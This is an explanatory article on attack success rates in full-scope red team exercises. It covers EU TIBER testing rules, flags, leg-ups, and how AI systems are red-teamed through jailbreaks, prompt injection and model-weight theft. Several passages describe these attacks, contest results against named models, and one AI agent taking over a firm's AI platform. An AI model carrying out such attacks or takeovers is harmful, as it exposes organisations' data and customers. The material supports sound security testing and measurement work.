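# Attack success rate in full-scope red team exercises as a measure of AI system resilience

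## What is a full-scope red team exercise, and what does its success rate count?

A full-scope red team exercise is a simulated attack on a whole working system, including the people who run it. An organisation hires testers, agrees with them on a few objectives and written rules, and gives them a fixed period to reach as many of the objectives as they can. The two sides then record which objectives the testers reached. Security teams often quote the share reached as an attack success rate and treat it as a measure of how well the system withstands attack. Researchers who test AI systems use the same term for a different fraction, and the two can differ widely even for the same exercise.

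The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team exercise* in its glossary of security terms as a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, under conditions that reflect the real world. Under this definition, the target is the organisation's work, so a particular machine matters only as far as that work depends on it.

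In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI assistant on its claims desk. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their policies and pays claims below 500 euros without staff approval. The board wants to know whether an outsider could abuse this arrangement, so it hires five testers, the red team, for twelve weeks. It sets four objectives: read a protected medical record, obtain payment on a policy that does not exist, change another customer's bank details, and delete the log of the assistant's payments. A written agreement, called the rules of engagement, lists what the red team may attack, how and when, and when it must stop. For instance, the testers may email and telephone the staff, but they may not take the claims desk offline.

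The insurer's security staff, the blue team, don't know about the exercise and treat whatever they notice as a real attack. Three senior employees do know, and they form the control team, which manages the exercise and steps in if it threatens to do real damage. If the red team gets stuck in week five, the control team can help by giving it something like an ordinary employee's login, so that it can spend the remaining weeks on the later stages of the attack. "Full-scope" means that the red team is free to choose its route, so it need not go through the AI assistant at all. If a telephone call to the helpdesk yields a password that opens the medical records, the first objective counts as reached.

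In the European Union, most of these terms appear in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets out how large banks and certain other financial firms must test themselves. It defines the red team, blue team, control team and leg-up, calls the objectives "flags", and requires at least twelve weeks of active testing. The tests run on live production systems. They are kept secret because staff who knew of a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

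### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the American government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security by having independent evaluators attack classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming event.

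The term "red teaming" became looser when people applied it to AI. NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, defines AI red teaming as any structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. That definition covers both an afternoon of hostile questions to a chatbot and the insurer's twelve-week exercise. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teaming in practice concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects the system around it. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, would rather treat it as a branch of the older security practice, which already has formal rules of engagement and experience in imitating realistic adversaries. They add that AI systems have bugs of their own, many of which nobody can patch.

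Two kinds of attack on AI systems come up throughout this subject. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI system reads, such as an email to the insurer's assistant, to make the system act for the attacker. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker is not the system's user. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

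### Penetration tests, benchmarks and bug bounties

Companies often group three other kinds of test with the full-scope exercise in their budgets or security reports, but those tests produce different things to count.

A penetration test looks for weaknesses in a defined target and tries to exploit them. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that publishes security guidelines, distinguishes it from a vulnerability scan, which only checks for known weaknesses. A penetration tester also exploits them to see how far an attacker could get and which data or business processes might suffer. According to the European Commission, conventional penetration tests give a detailed and useful picture of technical weaknesses, often in a single system in isolation, but do not assess a targeted attack against an entire firm with all its people, processes and technologies. For that, the Commission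 wants an "intelligence-led" red team test, in which a separate provider first studies who is likely to attack the firm and how, and the red team then imitates those attackers. Despite this distinction, the official name for the red team test is "threat-led penetration testing".

At the insurer, a penetration tester might spend two weeks on the customer portal and hand over a list of twenty weaknesses in order of severity. The list helps the people who have to repair the portal, but it has no natural success rate because nobody set a number of objectives beforehand. It also doesn't show whether a patient caller could bypass the portal altogether. In practice, penetration tests and red team exercises overlap, since a good penetration tester also follows a weakness to its consequences.

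A benchmark feeds a model a fixed set of inputs and scores the replies automatically. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives its purpose as systematic, reproducible and comparable assessment. Two laboratories can run the same benchmark and compare scores, which no one can do with two twelve-week exercises at two insurers. But a benchmark's inputs stay the same whatever the defender does, whereas a red team tries something else when an attack fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also points out that security benchmarks age fast, because they replay attacks written for older models.

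In a bug bounty, an organisation invites anyone to look for flaws and pays for each finding it accepts. There is usually no fixed team or closing date. The organisation never learns how many people tried and found nothing, so it can count successes but cannot calculate a success rate.

AI developers also use a form somewhere between these, the public contest with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran for a month in spring 2025 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions, in 44 simulated settings. A prize pool of 171,800 dollars rewarded the number of successful attacks, their speed and the first success against a target. As in a bounty, anyone could join and prizes depended on results, but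 the platform logged every attempt, so the organisers had the denominator for a success rate. They later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models as a benchmark. The contest had no blue team, no helpdesk to call and no real customers, so it tested AI agents without the organisation that would normally surround them.

### Two fractions with one name

Suppose the insurer's red team did in the end work mainly through the AI assistant, and that the control team counted each email or conversation with the assistant as one attempt. Its record might look like this:

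| Objective | Attempts | Successful attempts | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a protected medical record | 220 | 2 | Yes |
| Obtain payment on a policy that does not exist | 180 | 6 | Yes |
| Change another customer's bank details | 140 | 1 | Yes |
| Delete the log of the assistant's payments | 60 | 0 | No |
| Total | 600 | 9 | 3 of 4 |

The control team can now work out two attack success rates:

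Per-objective rate = objectives reached ÷ objectives set = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

Per-attempt rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts = 9 ÷ 600 = 1.5%

Both rates are correct, but a board would probably be alarmed by 75% and may well be reassured by 1.5%. The 75% is the share of objectives that a determined team achieved in twelve weeks. The 1.5% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and it depends heavily on how the testers spent their time. If they had sent the email that obtained a false payment another 200 times, and it had worked every time, the per-attempt rate would have risen to 26% while the per-objective rate stayed at 75%.

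The per-objective rate is the natural one for a full-scope exercise, because an attack that runs for weeks through emails, phone calls and stolen logins does not divide easily into attempts. The European Commission's regulation defines the flags and the "attack path" that leads to them, but its list of definitions does not include "attempt". AI researchers tend to calculate the rate per attempt, since conversations with a model are easy to count separately and a program can run thousands of them. Srivastava and colleagues define the attack success rate as the proportion of jailbroken responses among all the inputs sent.

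AI papers also use the term for rates that do not fit that definition. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) start from the usual description, the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person, a simple rule or another model) counts as successful. They argue that the term is misleading because the jailbreak studies they examined actually report the fraction of *goals* met. A goal is one harmful request, and studies differ in how many tries they allow for each. Such a rate is more like the insurer's 75% than its 1.5%. It is best described as success within *K* attempts, where *K* is the number of tries allowed per goal, and it rises with *K*. When the organisers of the 2025 contest ran their benchmark, a single query per target made models break their rules on 20 to 60% of the targets, and ten queries brought the share close to 100% for most models.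 Readers therefore need to check what a paper's attack success rate counts and what it is divided by.

Published results show the same gap as the invented insurer's. Dziemian and colleagues report on a later contest in which 464 participants tried prompt injections against 13 models, all since superseded by newer ones. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet participants achieved 13 of their 37 objectives against it, or 35%. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and achieved all 37 objectives. The success rate against the Google model was therefore 17 times as high when measured by attempts, but just under three times as high when measured by objectives. Both measures rank the two models in the same order, but they would give very different advice to a buyer deciding how much more to pay for the more resistant one.

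The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In that contest, participants could try an attack and see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The organisers counted 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They divided successes by tries, which gives 3.2% over all models. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

### The four parts of resilience

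A success rate is of interest mainly as evidence of a system's resilience. NIST's glossary defines *operational resilience* as the ability to resist, absorb, and recover from or adapt to an adverse occurrence that may cause harm. A separate NIST definition for information systems requires a system to keep operating under attack, in a degraded state if necessary, and to quickly restore its essential functions afterwards. Neither definition includes detecting the attack, though people can hardly contain an intrusion that none of them has noticed. However, *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (NIST, 2024) lists detection as a separate function, alongside protection, response (which includes containing the effects) and recovery.

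Together, these give four abilities: to resist an attack, notice it, limit the damage and recover. The insurer's assistant resists when it ignores the instructions in a forged email. The insurer notices the attack if a clerk or a monitoring program flags the unusual payment. The 500-euro ceiling and a manager who can switch the assistant off both limit the loss. The insurer recovers by getting the money back, correcting the bank details and reopening the claims desk.

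When a model is tested on its own, the per-attempt success rate measures little besides resistance, since no defenders are present to notice the attack. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe is a partial exception. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid the manipulation from the user, so the score partly reflected the user's chance of noticing.

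In a full-scope exercise, the per-objective success rate mixes several abilities together. When the insurer's red team failed to delete the payment log, the log may have been out of its reach, which would be resistance, or the blue team may have seen the intruders coming and locked their account, which would be noticing and limiting. The result is recorded as "No" in either case. Recovery hardly affects the rate, because the count for an objective closes when the red team reaches it. Two insurers whose red teams each reached three of four objectives would both have a rate of 75%, even if one spotted the false payment within the hour and recovered the money by evening while the other learned of it from the final report.

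In *Measuring the Success of Your Adversary Simulations*, Lang (2025) of TrustedSec, an American firm that sells these exercises, uses "success" to describe the exercise as a whole, whereas the success rate counts only the attacker's successes. In his view, an exercise has not failed just because the red team tried everything and reached no objective, and reaching every objective does not make it successful if the team didn't work with the defenders. He wants clients to record the mean time to detect the attackers and the mean time to respond to them at each step along the attack path. Someone has to log those times during the exercise, because no one can reconstruct them later from a count of objectives.

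## How are the objectives, rules and time limit of an exercise set?

Months before the first attack, someone chooses the objectives, forbids certain methods and sets the time limit, and each choice affects how many objectives the red team reaches. The EU's procedure for testing financial firms is the most useful example, because regulators have written down nearly every step.

The European Commission's regulation sets out what a test must include, and the firms it covers have to comply. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, provides the working instructions in a framework called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, the framework has no legal force of its own, and the legislation takes precedence over it. Firms normally take a test at least every three years. A supervisory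 authority starts it with a written notification and appoints a test manager, an official who follows the test and approves its main documents but does not run it.

### From critical functions to flags

The firm first lists its "critical or important functions", meaning activities whose disruption would seriously harm its finances, its services or its compliance with its licence, and then decides which to test. The European Commission tells firms to consider factors such as how much the rest of the sector depends on a function, how easily another provider could replace it, and the function's symbolic or political status. The firm must give a reason for every function it leaves out, and both its management body and the authority must approve the choice.

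The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) suggests a maximum of about ten functions per test. For each one, the control team names the systems that support it and sets at least one preliminary flag per system. It also states which security property the flag concerns:

- confidentiality: only authorised people can read the data
- integrity: nobody has improperly altered the data
- authenticity: data and users are what they appear to be
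- availability: the system works when people need it

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) contains a worked example for payments between banks. The supporting systems connect the bank to SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment messages. For the integrity flag, the red team must demonstrate the theft of funds by changing the receiving accounts. For the availability flag, it must demonstrate that it could disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT systems and so delay payments. The firm has to write down what must happen for each flag to count as reached. The *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), a form from the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank), has a column for this and calls for wording that senior managers can follow.

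The wording of an objective affects the success rate, because an easier wording would probably produce a higher rate against the same defences. The availability flag requires only the ability to disrupt payments, because the regulation forbids testers from deliberately interrupting critical functions. A red team with the necessary access can claim the flag, while a real attacker would still have to carry out the disruption before anyone stopped it. Similarly, the insurer's red team would find it easier to show that the AI assistant would approve a payment on a non-existent policy than to obtain the money.

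The success rate also depends on how many flags are listed. Ten functions with three systems each produce at least thirty preliminary flags, but the ECB does not expect the red team to attack every function in scope. If the red team attacks five of thirty flags and reaches four, the firm could report a success rate of 80%, counting only the flags attacked, or 13%, counting all the flags listed.

British regulators derive their objectives in much the same way as the EU. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) describes tests that imitate attackers who want to disrupt a firm's "important business services" and the people, processes and technology behind them. The Bank of England divides a test into initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure, whereas the EU combines the middle two into one testing phase. CREST, a body that accredits security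 testing companies, also recommends starting from services in its guidance on testing financial firms, with the firm basing its objectives on the compromises of supporting systems it would fear most. The main difference is that the EU has put its minimum number of scenarios and weeks into law, while CBEST is a supervisory tool.

### Threat scenarios and the test plan

After the authority approves the scope, an outside company called the threat intelligence provider usually spends four to six weeks researching likely attackers. It looks for what they could learn in advance, such as leaked passwords, outdated software and details that employees have posted online. It then proposes scenarios that imitate different attackers and methods.

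The control team's lead selects at least three threat scenarios. The European Commission requires each one to describe the whole route from the first entry to the flag. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. No more than one may depart from known threats, for example to try out an attack that experts expect in the future. The ECB calls this one "scenario-X".

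The insurer's four objectives would not meet these requirements, since none of them involves stopping a service. The insurer would have to add one that does, such as showing that an outsider could halt all claims payments. A difficult fifth objective would probably lower the attack success rate and an easy one would raise it, even though the insurer's security would be the same.

The red team next spends two or three weeks turning the scenarios into a test plan. For each scenario, it names the attacker it will imitate, the attacker's motive, the target systems, the flags and the path it expects to follow. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) lets testers improvise with methods that are not in the plan when an obstacle blocks the planned path. Improvising makes success more likely, and a competent attacker would do the same.

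The flags can change too. The control team may revise them after reading the threat report, and the ECB also permits changes in response to the progress of the attack. Changes can be justified, for example when the firm replaces a target system halfway through. But if the insurer had dropped the payment log from its objectives in week ten because the red team was making no progress on it, its per-objective rate would have risen from 75% to 100%. To interpret the rate, a reader needs the original list of flags and a record of every later change.

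### What the rules of engagement contain

The red team and the control team also agree on the rules of engagement. In the EU scheme, the contracts and the test plan contain most of these rules. The European Commission and the ECB expect the parties to settle at least the following points before the attack begins.

| Point | Content | Effect on the red team's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | The plan lists allowed and forbidden techniques. Testers may never destroy equipment without permission, alter data in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupt critical functions, add systems to the scope on their own authority or disclose results. | Lower, because criminals observe no such limits |
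| Deceiving staff | The plan sets ethical limits on deception and protects the privacy of the people involved. Contracts rule out blackmail, threats and bribes. | Lower, especially when getting in |
| Points of entry | Testers may use any part of the firm's own IT to get to a flag. For suppliers' systems, the firm needs contracts that allow testing. | Higher with more ways in, lower if suppliers stay off limits |
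| Communication | All parties use secure channels and a code name for the test. The control team can reach every tester. | No effect unless a leak alerts the defenders |
| Stopping | The control team's lead can suspend the test if it endangers data, equipment or services. | Lower if nobody adds the lost time back |
| Testers' traffic | Before the start, the red team gives the control team and the test manager the domain names, email addresses and other identifiers it will use, as far as it knows them. They can then tell a real attack from the test. | No effect as long as the blue team does not see the list |
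| Changes | The control team's lead and the test managers must both approve changes to the scope, timetable or flags. | Higher or lower, depending on the change |

Most of these rules protect the firm, its staff and its customers, and they make the red team weaker than the attackers it imitates. The difference is largest where an attack depends on people. For example, the red team can't bribe a claims handler at the insurer as a criminal could, so the exercise provides no evidence on how the insurer would cope with a bribed employee. If the red team fails, the rules may be part of the reason.

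### Secrecy and the control team

Only the control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the control team as small as possible. The team has a lead with direct access to senior management, a few experts on the firm's business and IT, and usually one top executive. The lead can expect to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase. Members sign non-disclosure agreements, partly for their own protection, since it is hard to do this much work without making colleagues suspicious. The control team also needs a reliable way to learn of every alarm the testers set off.

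When the blue team raises the alarm, the control team normally lets the response run so that the firm can see how well its staff perform. It steps in if the response would harm the business or wrongly involve outsiders. The ECB gives the examples of a blue team that shuts down critical servers and an employee who reports the attack to the police. The control team lead then pauses the test and resolves the problem while revealing as little as possible.

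These interventions are necessary, but they also protect the red team. Shutting down the servers might have ended a real attack, though with serious disruption, but in the test the attackers can carry on afterwards. Similarly, when an employee discovers the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue without exposing the test. If there is no other way to continue, the European Commission allows the testers and the blue team to work together openly for a limited period, which it calls purple teaming. One version is "catch-and-release", in which the defenders detect the testers and the testers then resume the attack. The purple teaming period counts towards the minimum length of the test. A flag that the red team reaches after being released shows what an attacker could have done if the defenders had not stopped it.

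Other decisions favour the defenders. If the testers find a critical weakness, the control team may have it repaired immediately, which can close the route to a flag. If news of the test leaks to the blue team, the testers are also less likely to succeed, and the authority may refuse to certify the test.

### Why twelve weeks

The European Commission drew on earlier TIBER-EU tests when it set the twelve-week minimum for the active phase, so that testers would have time to go through every stage of an attack and reach the flags. The phase must be longer if the size of the firm or the number of companies involved requires it. Time spent writing the plan and the final report does not count toward the minimum. If the earlier steps take as long as the ECB's guidance allows for, about 42 to 45 weeks pass between the notification and the end of the attack, and the red team attacks for little more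 than a quarter of that time.

The test plan divides each scenario into three stages, called "in", "through" and "out". The testers get into the firm's systems, move through them towards the target, and get out after acting on their objective. Since the flags come late in this sequence, a red team that spends ten weeks getting in may well reach none of them. The testers may run the scenarios one after another or at the same time.

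The testers report their progress to the control team and the test manager at least once a week, so they can see which scenario has fallen behind. The ECB also strongly recommends daily meetings. Testers can also lose time because of the firm's calendar, for instance when they have to leave certain systems alone while the accountants prepare quarterly statements. The control team, the testers, the intelligence provider and the test managers decide together when the active phase ends.

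Twelve weeks is short compared with a real campaign. If the red team runs the minimum of three scenarios one after another, it has four weeks for each. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, by mnemonic, a security company that carries out these tests, gives the red team's time as four to six weeks per scenario and an advanced attacker's as six months to two years, very roughly 4 to 26 times as long. These are the company's own estimates, but few would dispute that advanced attackers have more time. More time usually helps the attacker, although each extra week also gives the defenders another chance to notice something.

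Commercial exercises outside the EU scheme can be much shorter. The standard version of Secureworks' *Adversary Simulation Exercise* lasts four weeks, and clients can pay for more. Two firms can both report an attack success rate of 0%, but one that held out for twelve weeks has better evidence of its security than one that held out for four.

### Leg-ups and assumed-breach starts

Leg-ups, or help given to the testers, make up for some of the missing time. The regulation allows them only when the testers cannot advance on their own and there is no reasonable alternative. The ECB wants the test plan to list possible leg-ups in advance, with what each consists of, who will provide it and by what date, so that the control team can step in without delay if the testers miss a milestone. The test manager must approve each leg-up, and it must be logged. The control team should not give the testers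 access to a flag or switch off security controls.

mnemonic distinguishes three types of leg-up and prefers the smallest that will do. The mildest is information that the testers could have found by themselves with more time. Next comes assistance, for example when a member of the control team clicks on a link as a deceived employee would. The company considers this option when a phishing campaign stalls because too few people click, since ethical rules stop its testers from using the cruellest pretexts. The last resort is direct access to a system or account. A leg-up for one scenario does not carry over to another.

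In one of mnemonic's tests, the red team spent weeks trying to get in through a handful of internet-facing servers and failed, even with extra information. With the authority's agreement, the control team then installed a hidden access point on a server, and the testers used it to complete the whole scenario. In another scenario, the testers controlled a server and were waiting for a certain type of administrator to log in, so the control team got one to do so. Giving the testers a password would have been quicker, but it would have deprived the blue team of traces it could have noticed.

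The company expects some readers to call this cheating. It answers that a test should teach the firm as much as possible, and that the firm learns little while the testers spend their remaining weeks searching for a flaw they are unlikely to find. That argument is good if the purpose is training, but weaker if the result is used as a measurement. The ECB expressly allows a leg-up when the firm has succeeded in protecting itself. The testers can therefore reach every flag at a firm whose outer defences held for weeks, which gives the same 100% attack success rate as at a firm whose defences failed on the first day. This is one reason the red team's report has to list the leg-ups.

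An assumed-breach exercise goes further and starts with the attacker already inside. Secureworks sells a two-week version in which the testers begin with a compromised computer or a stolen login. In the four-week version, they try to break in first and switch to an assumed breach if they have not succeeded by an agreed time. The effect on the success rate is easiest to see by splitting an attack into two parts:

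Chance of reaching an objective = chance of getting in × chance of reaching it from inside

If a red team had a 50% chance of breaking into the insurer and an 80% chance of reaching the medical records from there, its overall chance would be 40%. In an assumed-breach exercise, where the testers start inside, it would be at least 80%, because they could also spend the time they saved on the later stages. The second figure doesn't measure how hard it is to get in, but it is more useful to a firm that expects somebody to get in sooner or later and wants to know what would happen next.

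### How objectives go wrong

Even a long time limit is of little use if the objectives are poor. *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026), by SpecterOps, a security company that sells red team exercises, describes several exercises that went wrong. It doesn't name the clients or give figures, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

In one exercise, the scope was so broad that people at the client had different ideas of what the testers were supposed to prove. The testers found real weaknesses, but the client's managers were unsure what to make of them. In other exercises, the red team lost days working out which systems mattered. Losing time this way lowers the testers' chance of reaching a target. An objective such as "assess our security posture" has no clear end point, so if it is counted in the success rate, somebody has to decide afterwards whether it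 was reached, and may judge generously or strictly.

Some objectives are precise but name a method when the client cares about the damage. SpecterOps gives the example of an instruction to obtain the login of a domain administrator, who controls most of a company's network. Attackers can often reach confidential data without that login, so a red team could copy all the customer records and still have a success rate of 0%. SpecterOps would rather ask whether an attacker with access to an ordinary office computer could reach confidential customer data. Similarly, it considers "Test our AI chatbot" too broad and suggests asking whether an ordinary user could read other users' conversations or run code on the supporting systems.

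Objectives can also go out of date. One client was changing its products and systems so quickly that several of the red team's early routes became irrelevant before the exercise ended. If a target disappears during the test but stays on the list, it counts as a successful defence even though the defences did nothing to protect it. The EU's procedure for changing flags deals with this problem, but the same flexibility could let a firm drop an awkward objective.

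The number of objectives is harder to settle. SpecterOps builds each exercise around one primary objective and pursues others only after resolving it. In its experience, when a client asks for two or three, the testers have to decide during the attack where to concentrate, and the client gets incomplete answers to all of them. The EU requires at least three scenarios, partly because a supervisor wants to know about several functions that other firms depend on, while a private client may have only one decision to make. The EU also gives testers more time and requires them to draw up a timetable for each scenario beforehand, which should reduce the improvisation that SpecterOps complains about.

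An exercise with a single objective can only have a success rate of 0% or 100%. Setting several objectives allows rates in between, but in a fixed number of weeks the testers may miss some objectives simply because they gave them less attention.

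## What changes when the target is an AI system?

A control team can scope a test of an AI system in much the same way as a test of a bank, by identifying something the organisation must not lose, setting objectives and writing down the rules. The target is less familiar because part of it is a model, which produces replies from patterns learned in training, so even its developer cannot list in advance everything it will do. The rest is ordinary software that ordinary employees run. The control team has to decide which of these parts the red team may attack and settle several points that hardly arise in a test of a payment network.

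### The three layers in scope

Microsoft's AI red team sorts the products it attacks into "models" and "systems" (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). A model typically runs on a cloud server and answers whatever users send it. A system connects a model to other software, for example in an assistant that can search a user's files. A full-scope exercise adds a third layer, the servers and the staff.

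| Layer | What it contains | Typical objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model, including its training to refuse certain requests | Obtain forbidden assistance, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon |
| Application or agent | The model's instructions, the filters on what goes in and out, and the tools, documents and accounts it can use | Make the agent act for an outsider; read another user's data |
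| Infrastructure and staff | Servers, cloud accounts, code, suppliers and employees with access | Copy the model's weights; steal training data or customer records |

At the model layer, the attacker is usually a user who attempts a jailbreak. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, looks for jailbreaks that yield help with hacking. Its testers use 20 tactics to seek eight kinds of help, from scouting a target to stealing data. Machines can do much of this work. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one operator with an AI agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, and the model that wrote the attacks also judged the replies.

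At the agent layer, the attacker is often an outsider who relies on prompt injection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how such attackers get more openings as agents work with more emails, websites and other outside material.

The most valuable target in the infrastructure is often the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further until it no longer refuses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model weights, training data and customer data among the company's critical assets. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) distinguishes measures that make a model harder to misuse from measures that protect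 its weights from theft, and a developer can do well at one and badly at the other.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes ten controls that protect the weights of its stronger models, including a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, since the weight files run to several terabytes, and a requirement that a second employee approve requests for access. Anthropic designed this protection against criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The objective "copy the weights" is therefore incomplete until the control team names the attacker. If a red team imitating a criminal gang got the weights, Anthropic's defences would have failed at their stated purpose, but the same result from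 a team imitating a foreign intelligence service would only confirm a limit that the company has already admitted.

The exclusions were still in place in August, when Anthropic published its next risk report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic said that no frontier developer yet meets the higher standard. It also blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell which ones a red team should focus on.

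A red team can often reach the same objective through more than one layer. To read private data, it might get the model to repeat something from its training, trick an agent into looking up someone else's file, or break into the database behind both. The easiest route may have little to do with AI. According to *Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy Milliman, an AI agent took over the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours in February 2026. It used an ordinary database flaw and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. Microsoft's team found a similar problem in an AI product that processes videos, where an outdated component could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

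### What tests of the model alone leave out

Testing a model on its own is quick and cheap, but the results can be misleading about the finished product. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack on a model may not work against the product built on it, and that a red team that looks only at the model will probably miss flaws in the input filters, databases and cloud services around it. For example, a 20% success rate against the model alone would overstate the danger of a product whose filters catch most of those attacks, but understate the danger of one whose customer database is open to the internet.

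A test of the model also can't show how much a failure would matter. One customer might use the model to write short stories and another to summarise patients' medical records, and a wrong or leaked answer would do far more harm in the second case.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that red teams must test AI systems as a whole. They point out that components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if the controls around them are good enough. They also cite a review of 99 published red team papers on AI and 69 on conventional security. The AI papers all described attacks on an AI component, but none reported planning the engagement, scanning the target or breaking into its software. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. The review covers only published work, so companies may run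 more complete exercises in private.

Other researchers think AI is fundamentally different from other software. They want separate reporting centres and bug bounties for AI flaws, and they worry that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues counter that attackers take the easiest route and do not care whether a flaw counts as an AI problem or a software problem. This is convincing when the objective is something like stealing customer records, where any route will do. It is less convincing for forbidden assistance, because the harm comes from the model's response and an attacker may not need to break into anything.

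Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model that reads untrusted material can produce any output, and that it may reveal any private information it receives. A control team can build an exercise on that assumption, much like an assumed-breach start, by giving the red team control of the agent's replies from the first day. The testers then find out what the agent's accounts and permissions allow. Robby Winchester of SpecterOps takes a similar view in CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026), a discussion recorded at the Black Hat security conference. He treats an AI tool as one more application, and advises companies to ask what access it needs and which identities it uses. He warns that even an agent that a company gives to its own security staff could give an attacker a way to take over the network.

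### Attempts, version, access and judges

An attack on an ordinary software flaw usually keeps working until someone fixes the flaw. A generative model's output is partly random, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible, and recommend repeated runs. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

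Success within *K* attempts rises with *K*, and a short calculation shows how fast. Suppose an input makes an agent break its rules in 2% of conversations. If the tries are independent of each other, then:

Chance of at least one success in *K* tries = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^*K*

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 tries, 64% after 50 and 98% after 200. A red team that stopped after 10 tries would probably report that the agent had resisted, but after 200 it would almost certainly report that the agent had failed. The control team therefore has to fix the number of attempts before the exercise starts. Real attackers have no such limit, and a very low one makes the defence look stronger than it is. A sensible limit is about as many messages as an outsider could send before somebody blocked the account.

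The target may also change during the exercise. A developer can replace the model behind a product, and the company that uses it can rewrite the agent's instructions or add a filter in an afternoon. The scope document therefore has to name the exact versions of the model and its safeguards, since the weights alone don't identify the target. According to rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests, so a red team could get quite different results from the two. A company that cannot freeze the version for the whole exercise can record the date of each change and count the attempts before and after it separately.

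The control team must also state the testers' level of access. Testers who use the public product meet the same filters and limits as any customer. Testers who use a programming interface can send inputs to the model from their own software, often without the product's safeguards. Testers who have the model's weights can calculate which change to an input is most likely to make the model fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as these calculations, which take a lot of computation and need access that most commercial systems don't provide. For most products, then, a red team with public access imitates an outside attacker fairly well. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them and study their internals.

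Some objectives also need an expert judge. Anyone can check whether the testers have read a protected record, but it takes a chemist or a virologist to decide whether a reply would help someone make a weapon. Microsoft's team found that a model can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The control team needs to hire the experts and agree on a written standard with them before the attack, so that the results can't influence the standard.

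For example, under Scale AI's standard, graders first score the user's request without looking at the model's reply, because a harmless reply can make a malicious request look innocent. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A working vulnerability scanner counts as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical finding if the user named a victim.

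### What AI developers have published

Microsoft has published the fullest account. Its AI red team grew out of existing security testing and became an official team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, it carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. For each operation, the team describes the system, the person it is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the resulting damage. It plans by starting with the damage and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. In one operation, the testers combined weaknesses in the model and in the software around it to take private user data.

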